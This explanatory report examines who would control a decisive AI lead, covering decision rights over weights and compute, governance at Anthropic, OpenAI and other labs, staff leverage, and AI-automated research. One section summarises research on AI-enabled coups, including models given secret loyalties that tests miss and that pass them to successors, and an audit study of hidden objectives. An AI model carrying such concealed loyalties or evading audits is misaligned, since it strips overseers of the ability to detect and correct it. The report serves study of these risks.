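# Who would hold a decisive AI lead: a company, a state or a coalition

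## What it means to hold a decisive AI lead

The AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini come from a handful of companies, because few others can pay for the chips, electricity and staff needed to train them. Frontier companies are those that can train models at or near the best in the world. The leading ones in late 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American, and they overtake one another every few weeks. Some researchers and company heads think one project could pull so far ahead that nobody else could catch it or stop it. The company that built the system might then decide how to use that lead, or the decision might fall to the government with power over that company, or to a coalition, meaning several states or several companies that share control of one project or of their members' projects.

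### Advantage, automated research and takeoff

Such a lead is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that its holder could, if it chose, prevent all others from challenging it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first explicitly defined the phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as having enough technological and other advantages to achieve "complete world domination". The advantage depends on its holder's situation, according to *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the EA Forum's online encyclopedia of effective altruism, since a technology that was sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy. According to the same entry, it perhaps requires that no existing or future attack could unseat the holder.

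A decisive advantage is a capacity, and what comes of it depends on who decides whether to use it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It did not try to use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own, and people still argue over whether its small early stock would have been enough to do so.

These arguments most often rely on automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train better AI systems with little or no human involvement. *OpenAI行政總裁奧特曼預判AI三種終局 最壞可癱瘓公司硬件算力*, an article from the Hong Kong news site HK01, describes this cycle as recursive self-improvement, its other common name. An AI system helps improve its own architecture, training methods or development process, the improved system does the same job better, and the cycle repeats. Once the cycle needs little human help, research could speed up sharply, and the first firm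 to reach that point might build an advantage that its competitors could hardly overcome.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability in research to far beyond it. Writers call a takeoff soft if it is gradual and hard if it is abrupt. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, illustrates the hard kind with a hypothetical android that works with its makers to redesign itself repeatedly until it nears superintelligence. A soft takeoff might still produce a decisive lead, as the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo claims in the title of a 2019 essay. Suppose two firms are six months apart, and the leader's automated researchers do in one month what used to take ten. When the follower reaches the point where the leader began, the leader has made five years of progress at the old pace. The factor of ten is invented, and the calculation assumes that the leader keeps its results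 secret and does not run short of chips.

Some doubt that such a large lead would arise, because competing developers have so far stayed close behind one another and methods spread between them. Others accept that one actor might get far ahead but doubt that it could turn the lead into power over everyone else. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* treats the move from lead to power as an assumption behind much AI policy thinking and sets out to test it one concrete pathway at a time.

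### Four decision rights

Who would control a lead is a separate question from how likely the lead is, and it gets confusing because "control" covers several powers. A trained model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, and whoever has the file and enough chips can run the model. The chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI are called compute. Control of a lead can be divided into four decision rights.

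| Decision right | What its holder can do | What its holder still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Custody of the weights | Copy, move, lend or delete the model | Chips to run it on |
| Control of the compute | Start, stop and ration training and use | A model worth running |
| Direction of the research | Choose what the next model is for and what automated researchers work on | The means to carry out the choice |
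| Authority over release and use | Decide who may use the model, and for what | Any way to build or run it |

One organization can control the model, the chips, permission to release, and the data center's land and power, but control can also be split. Suppose a firm trains the best model in the world and keeps the only copy of the weights. It rents chips from a cloud provider, a ministry in its home country can veto release, and the data center is in a foreign country. If the firm wants to use the model to develop a new generation of drugs or weapons, the cloud provider can suspend its account. The ministry can forbid the sale, though it cannot make the model do anything. The foreign government can cut the electricity or send police into the data center. A raid would give it the chips, but it would get the model only if a readable copy of the weights was there. Only the firm can put the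 model to work, and it can do so only while the other three allow it.

The example also shows three relations to a lead that people often conflate. Owning it means holding legal title, which brings the profits and usually a vote on who sits on the board. Commanding it means having people and machines carry out one's instructions about what the system does next. Blocking it means being able to stop someone else's instruction without being able to replace it. A pension fund with shares in Google owns a small part of Google's AI but commands none of it. The host government in the example owns no part of the model but could halt it the same day.

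Any number of parties can hold a veto over the same model. Command is harder to share, because someone has to decide what the system does when the parties disagree. By definition, a decisive advantage requires a holder that can choose, so when several parties can block one another, the lead is decisive only if they agree or if the one in command finds a way around the others' vetoes.

Vetoes also differ in scope. The power to forbid a model's release does not by itself let a ministry control how a firm uses the model internally, including for automated AI research. A firm could obey every release rule and still go through a takeoff, so authority over use deserves as much attention as authority over release, even though most of the visible practice in 2026 concerns release.

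According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Google worked with the US government on screening and testing the model before release, then opened it first to people who defend computer networks, with wider access to follow. Google presented the slow rollout as its own deliberate approach. By that account, the government examined the model, but Google decided how to release it. The government's role can change quickly, though. The business magazine Inc. Russia notes that Washington still relies on voluntary checks before release, yet in June it put export restrictions on Anthropic over possible vulnerabilities in a model, and the company temporarily shut off access.

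### The three outcomes Altman described

In October 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told his staff about three ways the AI race might end. The Information first reported the talk on October 19 under the headline *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, and presented the three as proposals the industry has discussed for developing AI safely. The report relies on people familiar with the meeting, so the public knows Altman's wording and emphasis only secondhand.

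One of the three was an international inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors the use of nuclear energy. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that it would audit the most powerful systems before launch and control the world's consumption of compute. Altman and two of his OpenAI co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a version of the idea in May 2023, according to HK01. The companies would keep their weights and continue to direct their research, while the inspectorate could block releases and would have some control over compute. Its weakness is that it would depend, according to Inc. Russia, on cooperation from the countries that build advanced models, including China.

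Altman called the merged laboratory the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who has suggested an AI counterpart to CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries run together. The leading laboratories would join one organization or work under it, and it would supply models to the participating countries. Others have proposed versions of this arrangement. It would end competition between laboratories, and so remove the incentive to launch ever stronger systems without enough safety work. But one body would then hold all four decision rights. HK01 raises the worry that putting the best models, people and compute in one place creates the concentration of power that such plans are meant to prevent.

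The single-firm scenario, or "Eliezer plan", is named after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety who has long warned that superintelligence could escape human control. In it, one developer is first to build a system that improves itself, gains overwhelming economic power, and uses that power to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the specialized chips that most AI runs on. Accounts differ on what the melting would involve. In Infobae's account, the dominant firm cuts off rivals' access to chips. In Inc. Russia's, it leaves no compute for anyone else and, at the extreme, switches off other people's. *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"*, in the Brazilian newspaper Correio do Estado, says the phrase need not mean physical melting.

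A firm that buys up the world's chips is doing business and needs chipmakers to sell to it and governments to allow it, but disabling chips in other people's data centers is an attack, and the affected governments would see it as one. The motive can differ too. HK01 ascribes to Yudkowsky the position that whoever first has superintelligence must act decisively to keep others from building dangerous versions of it. The firm Altman describes could have that purpose, or could simply want the market.

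Altman appeared to favor the inspectorate. The Pakistani newspaper The News International quotes him in *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) as saying of the single firm, "Obviously I think that one's terrible," and he reportedly included it only for completeness. He had expressed a similar view on the record in a July podcast, where he called it terrible for one company, person or model to have more power than the rest of the world combined, and predicted long-term disaster even if such concentration brought some safety benefit at first. But he also told the staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors, and the company intends to decide within a year which of the three outcomes it will formally support. His reported preference is therefore a leaning, and he heads a firm that is still racing and that Inc. Russia describes as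 preparing to sell shares to the public.

Altman's list has no outcome in which a single national government holds the lead. The inspectorate and the merged laboratory are both coalitions, and the remaining case is a company. Yet a dominant firm would be based in some country, whose government would have views about a private company able to shut down everyone else's computing. Infobae adds that no current regulatory framework directly addresses the risk of one firm amassing that much compute.

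### Who leads in late 2026

No company is close to a decisive lead on any public measure. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, relaunched its Intelligence Index on October 27. The index combines tests of coding, science, knowledge and office work, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led it with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that Google took first place a day later with 59. Anthropic regained the lead within three weeks when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. On November 17, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra second, five points above its predecessor, or at about 62. Google released Gemini 4 Neon the next day, and it placed third with 61. It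 was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

The AI commentator Zvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads only at maximum effort, and that one step lower the top models tie at 62. Other measures have different leaders. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity. In Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, Google had the top three places in the last full week of November, and Fable 5.2 came eighth.

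Chinese models are further behind. The best one in that Arena ranking, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 22nd, as IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the Intelligence Index at its October relaunch, 12 points behind the leader. In early December, Zvi took it as given in *AI #197* that closed American models have a large capabilities lead. These rankings cover only models that companies have let outsiders test, but a lead that grew out of automated research would show up first in models that nobody outside the company had seen.

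## Who commands a leading AI company

The executives and staff of the company that built a model would be able to use it before any outsider had seen it. On paper, shareholders elect a board of directors, the board hires and can fire the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the company. Frontier companies have changed this arrangement in different ways, mostly to keep outside investors from taking over. The changes mainly affect who picks the directors, and executives keep daily command of research, model weights and compute.

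### Founders who hold the votes

Mark Zuckerberg has the most straightforward control of his company. He is Meta's chief executive and board chair, and he holds about 60 percent of the shareholder votes, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. If Meta had a decisive lead, he could direct the model as chief executive and use his votes to replace a board that tried to stop him.

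Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, because their shares carry ten votes each, but Sundar Pichai runs the company as chief executive. They could replace the board and, through a new board, Pichai. To direct a model themselves, they would need Pichai's cooperation or a job that gave them authority over the model.

Elon Musk has both roles at SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company xAI in early 2026. Before the merger, a filing with the US communications regulator put his share of SpaceX's votes at about 79 percent. Power remained concentrated in his hands after SpaceX listed on the stock market later in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

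Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, with its seven co-founders sharing control. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it had to file before selling shares, describes the arrangement. The co-founders own a company called Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share. That share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic sells later. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four can decide how the Class F share is voted, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no majority agrees, the 50.1 percent is generally divided in the same proportions as the votes of the ordinary Class A shares, which the public can buy.

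The founders also own Class A shares. Each has about 1.6 percent of the total vote through personal holdings, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so the seven together have about 61 percent when they agree. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot outvote the other six. But he, Tom Brown (chief compute officer), Jared Kaplan (chief science officer) and Sam McCandlish (chief architect) could together direct the Class F share. The four founders best placed to run a secret research project could therefore also carry an ordinary shareholder vote.

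### A trust or foundation above the board

Anthropic's founders, however, do not choose most of its directors, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust has five seats, one of them empty, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; the national security specialist Richard Fontaine; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

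The trust can change who supervises Amodei, but Anthropic explicitly denies it any authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. It also cannot dismiss him directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The trustees would have to discover a problem, agree on it, and install directors willing to act, who would then have to meet and vote. If this took three weeks at the tenfold research speed imagined earlier, the company would meanwhile make as much progress as it used to make in about seven months.

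A vacant seat can also weaken the trust's majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, when the trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats but one of the four was vacant. The trust's three appointees therefore faced three directors elected by shareholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela. The charter let the chief executive break ties, so Amodei would have won a vote split along those lines.

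Others may be able to override the trust. In a June article on a Harvard Law paper about how AI companies protect their missions, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the arrangement. The October charter did not include this power, so loops concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees hold a separate class of shares that vote only on limited matters. If his reading is right, the trust can restrain the founders only when a good part of the staff agrees with it.

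Power shifts toward the trust as founders leave. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic buys back the Class F share for nothing. The trust would keep its power to appoint directors. A takeoff in the next few years would probably come well before the buyback.

In an October 2025 reorganization, OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new operating company and the sole right to appoint its directors, whom it can also remove. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees and other investors got the rest. Because the Foundation picks every director, it has more legal power over OpenAI's board than the trust has over Anthropic's. But nearly the same people sat on both the Foundation's and the company's boards at the start, including Altman,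 so they were largely supervising themselves. OpenAI promised the state attorneys general who reviewed the deal that it would separate the boards somewhat. One critic quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the agreement should the company's structure get in the way of a stock market listing.

| Company | Who chooses most of the board | Largest blocks of votes or shares |
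|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Seven co-founders: 50.1% of general votes through one share |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director | Microsoft about 27% and the Foundation about 26% of shares (October 2025) |
| Google | Shareholders, chiefly Page and Brin | Page and Brin: about half the votes |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg: about 60% of votes |
| SpaceX | Musk | Musk: about 79% of votes before the xAI merger |

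Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects against shareholders' profits. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors may turn down money for the sake of that purpose, and the company warns investors that it may do so. Outsiders have very little power to enforce this balance, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over it. Directors could also defend almost any use of a decisive lead as good for humanity.

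### The companies that supply the chips

Other companies often control the compute that a leading AI company uses. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on compute, by Mowshowitz's estimate, and several of its suppliers are also its investors. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock when Anthropic went public, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), and Anthropic can still ask Google for another $10 billion in financing, subject to conditions. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers loans to help Anthropic pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock.

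These stakes give Amazon and Google little formal power, because their Class N shares have no vote except where the law requires one. Their power comes from the data centers, because a provider can cut off a customer if the contract or a court order allows it. If Google cut off Anthropic, it would lose a large customer and damage its own investment. But Google also builds rival models, and it might accept those losses if Anthropic were about to gain an advantage that nobody could challenge.

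Providers can also warn governments about a model. Amazon reportedly told US officials about a weakness in Fable 5, an Anthropic model, before the government restricted it in June. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators", and that laboratories, providers and governments may end up sharing control over releases. That description fits a provider's role in releases, but a provider has only a veto over internal use. If the customer encrypts its work properly, the provider may see how many chips are busy but not what they are doing.

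Google, Meta and SpaceX run their own large data centers. If one of them had the lead, it could keep its most sensitive work there, and no outside provider could notice the work or shut it down.

An October 2025 agreement let Microsoft use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. It also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research, including models meant only for internal use. Those research rights were to end in 2030, or earlier if a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. Under such terms, Microsoft could ask for access to the model that created a lead, and OpenAI would have a reason to want the panel to confirm AGI quickly. The companies have renegotiated their partnership several times, so different terms might apply by the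 time OpenAI had a lead.

### Who could order a secret use

Suppose one of these companies has an unreleased model far ahead of everyone else's. The company's chief executive tells a small team to have the model plan a lobbying campaign to keep rivals from getting electricity for their data centers. The directors have never discussed using the model this way.

The order is probably lawful. Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, puts the board in charge of the company but lets it leave ordinary business to executives. A chief executive does not need a board vote for every job given to an internal model. The order would be unlawful if the board had forbidden this kind of use, if the plan served the chief executive's private interests at the company's expense, or if it involved a crime such as hacking the rivals. A bigger step, such as giving the campaign most of the company's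 chips, might need the board's approval. Whether the order is lawful therefore depends heavily on whether the board had already written a rule for internal use.

Nobody else could lawfully give the order alone. A single director has no authority over staff. Anthropic's founders can elect some directors through Founder LLC, but neither shareholders nor the trustees can instruct employees. A researcher with access to the weights could type the same request into the model, but doing so without permission would break company rules and perhaps the law on computer misuse. The chief executive and a few trusted technical staff already have the authority to do it openly within the company.

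The team would know first. Security staff might notice if they review records of how people use the model and the chief executive has not exempted the team. The directors would learn of it from the executives or from an employee who bypassed them. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that executives, as well as directors, must watch for serious warning signs in their area and report them upward. That duty offers less protection when the chief executive gave the order.

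Formal supervisors mostly depend on what the company shows them. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former Trump White House official Chris Liddell, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. OpenAI's Foundation has a safety committee that can halt a model's release, but the order in this example involves no release. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to go ahead with embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company. They could learn of a secret project early if the company let them see how its staff use its models as well as how the models perform in tests.

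In all five companies, the chief executive could probably start the project without telling the board, so the differences between the companies matter less here than the charts suggest. They differ mainly in what could happen once someone found out. Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's Foundation could replace the directors and, through them, the chief executive, while Zuckerberg and Musk could stay and replace their critics. Even a clear legal power to dismiss a chief executive may fail in practice. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

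### AI loyal to one person

In the lobbying example, any member of the team could refuse or tell the board. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what happens when AI can do the team's work. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought, they argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power over a country, including an established democracy. The plotters could be political leaders, military officers or the heads of AI companies.

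Coups are difficult because nobody can seize a country alone. A plotter needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and the attempt can collapse if enough of them refuse. If AI systems and robots could do those jobs, the plotter would need fewer people to agree. Davidson and his co-authors start from this reasoning and describe three ways AI could make a coup easier.

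One possibility is that AI systems are openly loyal to a single person. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems built to obey only him. An AI company's chief executive could do something similar on a smaller scale by automating the work of the research staff. The people who might have objected to an order would then no longer receive it. The company's legal structure would stay the same, but the board would lose its best source of information.

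People who control a model's training could also give it a secret loyalty that tests do not reveal. A government might then buy military systems from the company, find nothing wrong, and deploy machines that later act for someone else. If AI research is automated, a disloyal model could pass its loyalty on to successors it helps to design, so the plotter might need to plant it only once, perhaps when few people were checking.

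The third danger is exclusive access. A few people inside a company or government might be able to use AI that far exceeds human ability at strategy, persuasion, weapons design or hacking, while everyone else has weaker systems or none. They could use it to gain power gradually and legally until a coup became easy or unnecessary. A decisive lead already means that the company's AI is far ahead of what outsiders have, but it leaves open how many people inside the company share access to it.

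According to the Cairo Review, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public and gave it to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. Davidson and his co-authors might count that as a partial safeguard, since several independent groups could see what the model could do. It also shows that a company can decide for itself who may use a powerful model.

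They propose that AI companies write rules against helping anyone seize power illegitimately, build those rules into their models, and apply them to senior executives too. They also want companies to test models for secret loyalties and share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has sole access to them. Governments, they argue, should oversee the leading projects and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. A chief executive would find it much harder to hide a project if the model refused to work on it or if outsiders could use a comparable model to help detect it.

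A common doubt about decisive leads is that rivals stay close behind. If they do, exclusive access to capable models might not last long enough for anyone to overturn a government. But if these models spread more widely, more small groups could use them to attack infrastructure or cause disruption at a critical moment.

It is also hard to make an AI reliably loyal. A plotter would need a system that followed his wishes in situations nobody had tested, which is close to the unsolved problem of making AI do what its developers intend. A lapse in loyalty at the wrong moment would expose the plot. But a plotter willing to take risks might go ahead with a system that was loyal most of the time, so this unreliability only partly protects the public.

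Inspectors with enough access may be able to detect a hidden loyalty in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams, who did not know the goal, to investigate. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data all found it. The fourth could only send the model questions, as an ordinary customer would, and it failed. The planted goal was fairly harmless, and a determined insider might hide a loyalty better. An inspector limited to the public version of a model would have the same kind of access as the team that failed.

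Someone also has to run the safeguards. A government that fears a company's chief executive could install its own supervisors there, who might then become the small group with privileged access. Sharing the strongest model with more parties reduces that danger but gives thieves more places to steal it from and more people a chance to misuse it. Davidson and his co-authors want several independent bodies to check one another, which would leave the chief executive with less freedom than any of the five has now.

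## How much control depends on the staff

A frontier company's directors can tell its researchers what to work on but cannot make them stay. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that bar departing employees from joining a competitor. People who leave are not allowed to take the weights or the company's files, but they keep their know-how, such as why an earlier training run failed or which of a hundred proposed experiments deserves a large share of the chips. A company that lost most of its researchers would still have its best model and the compute to run it, but it might be unable to build the next one.

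### Five days at OpenAI

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors, including chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman of the board, and he and three senior researchers resigned the same day. On paper the directors' position was very strong, because they sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled the whole company. Shareholders could not vote them out, and Microsoft had no seat although it had committed about $13 billion.

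Investors and staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, but the talks failed, and on Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated the two men and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee who wanted one, and Microsoft's chief technology officer publicly offered to match their pay. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

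WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion when they fired Sam Altman. But Microsoft had offered to hire the whole staff. It owned the data centers OpenAI used and had a license to much of OpenAI's technology, so the team might have resumed work at Microsoft fairly quickly, leaving the board with a model and few people to improve it.

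Nobody had to carry out the threat, so we don't know how many of the 700 would have moved. They also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without Altman. Because the staff were defending their chief executive, the episode is good evidence that a board cannot easily remove a leader whom the staff support, but weaker evidence that staff could stop a leader they oppose.

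Protests against management have had mixed results. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2024, after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract. Employees worried about the pace of AI development have mostly relied on open letters, such as *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, and on individual resignations. These take little or no labor away from a company. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives", as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. His departure added to public pressure on the industry, but Anthropic still listed its shares about ten weeks later.

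### Hallard's case against seizure

A government that took over a frontier company would need the same researchers, and they might support it less than they supported Altman. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, John Hallard (2026) assumes that a determined government will find a legal way to get what it wants, but argues that coercion would destroy much of what it wanted to seize. Hallard spent several years in a technical role at a frontier company, and he wrote after the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic in February 2026.

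According to Hallard, AI companies have no settled recipe that new management could follow, as the new managers of a steel mill can. Their success depends on a few specialists in different parts of the work, and on how well particular teams work together. Meta hired leading researchers away from its rivals with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars and, when he wrote, still had not caught up. A government can confiscate chips, training data and code, but not know-how that nobody has written down. Many of the most valuable people are already rich, so extra pay does little to keep them, and no official can force a researcher to work 80-hour weeks.

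Hallard describes a fictional dispute between the government and Anthropic. The government first takes access to an existing model, then to the newest one, which refuses some military and surveillance work because of how Anthropic trained it. After a legal fight, the government forces the company to make a version without the refusals. The staff take twice the usual time to deliver it. Three or four key people resign within a month, probably starting with safety researchers, and their teams have to reorganize. Investors offer less money because they see that the government can take what they paid for, while the company still owes enormous sums for compute it ordered when funding was easy to get. The government guarantees its loans and asks in return for board seats and security clearances, which slow the work further. Customers leave for better products, and the government ends up controlling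 a company that has fallen behind.

No government has tried this on a frontier company, so nobody knows whether the damage would build up in this way. Hallard expects a captured model to fall behind the best commercial ones within about three months because several competitors are close behind its maker, but a company with a decisive lead has no close competitors. If the leader in the earlier example, which was five years ahead at the old pace of research, stopped all research on the day of the seizure, rivals working at the old pace would need five years to catch up. Rivals that had automated their own research and were moving ten times as fast would need six months. The government might therefore have plenty of time to use what it had taken, even if it never built another model.

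Fewer people might leave than Hallard's scenario requires. OpenAI's staff could threaten to go because another company was ready to employ all of them, but a government that had seized one company could also put pressure on the others. Hallard points out that many researchers depend on work visas, which officials can speed up or delay. Some employees would want the government in charge, and others would stay for their colleagues or their shares. However, Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, calls staffing the biggest hurdle for government-run AI and considers it naive to think that more money would solve it. He was writing about governments that build their own systems, whereas a government that seized a company would at least start with a staff.

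### How much of the research AI already does

A company could also use AI to replace the people who left. Most of the evidence on how far this has gone comes from the companies themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic announced, in *When AI builds itself*, that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May. This figure measures code-writing more than research, and people still had to check the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes that review as the company's new bottleneck.

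On September 6 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI defined the goal and judged whether it had met it.

Anthropic followed on September 17 with its R&D Automation Index, which rates research tasks on a scale from the research organization Epoch AI, running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, which includes work that AI does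 in large pieces under close human direction. None was at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI at that level would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution. Anthropic based the index on its internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the tasks.

In November, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported on an outside review in which it spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. Mowshowitz quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the current speedup to AI, which mainly helped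 human researchers and did little of the work alone. Readers cannot fully check these findings because, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

Staff estimates were much higher than the measured speedup. Employees who used Anthropic's strongest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They may have overestimated, or their own tasks may have gone much faster while the company still had to wait for experiments to finish or for senior people to decide what to try next.

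The newest figures, from November 18, are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of assignments to monitor a training run but only 25 percent of assignments to write the code that serves models to users. Researchers may have changed which jobs they gave to agents, so better models may explain only part of the rise.

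The ideas behind OpenAI's models still came mostly from people. Researchers credited humans with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers working on the first and largest stage of training had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024, which suggests that help from mid-level staff is already losing its value.

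### If 90 percent of the staff left

A simple formula, common in economics, shows how much these shares matter. Research output equals (staff)^h × (AI labor)^(1−h), where the exponent h, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output depends on people. If h is 0.9, losing 1 percent of the staff cuts output by about 0.9 percent. If staff and AI labor both start at 1 and 90 percent of the staff leave, staff falls to 0.1.

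| Dependence on people (h) | Output after 90% of staff leave | AI labor needed to restore output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13% of former level | 1 billion times as much |
| 0.5 | 32% | 10 times as much |
| 0.1 | 79% | About 1.3 times as much |

At h = 0.9 a walkout would practically end the research, and buying more chips could not make up for it. At h = 0.1 the company would lose about a fifth of its output and could recover by running 30 percent more AI labor. Nobody has measured h at a frontier company, and the 26 percent in Anthropic's index is not an estimate of it. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) puts the number surveyed at 101. But researchers who imagine their team shrinking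 by 40 percent probably imagine keeping its best members, who might be the first to leave in a walkout.

The formula assumes that enough AI labor can always replace a missing person. It can badly understate the loss if only people can do some tasks. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and a fifth of their work, such as choosing research directions, needs people. That work takes 200 people. If 900 employees leave and AI takes over everything else, the remaining 100 can do only half of the work that needs people, and research runs at half speed however many agents the company adds. If only a twentieth of the work needs people, 50 are enough and the company loses no speed. This assumes that the 100 who stay know how to do the work. If the only five people who understand one stage of training have left, that stage may stop.

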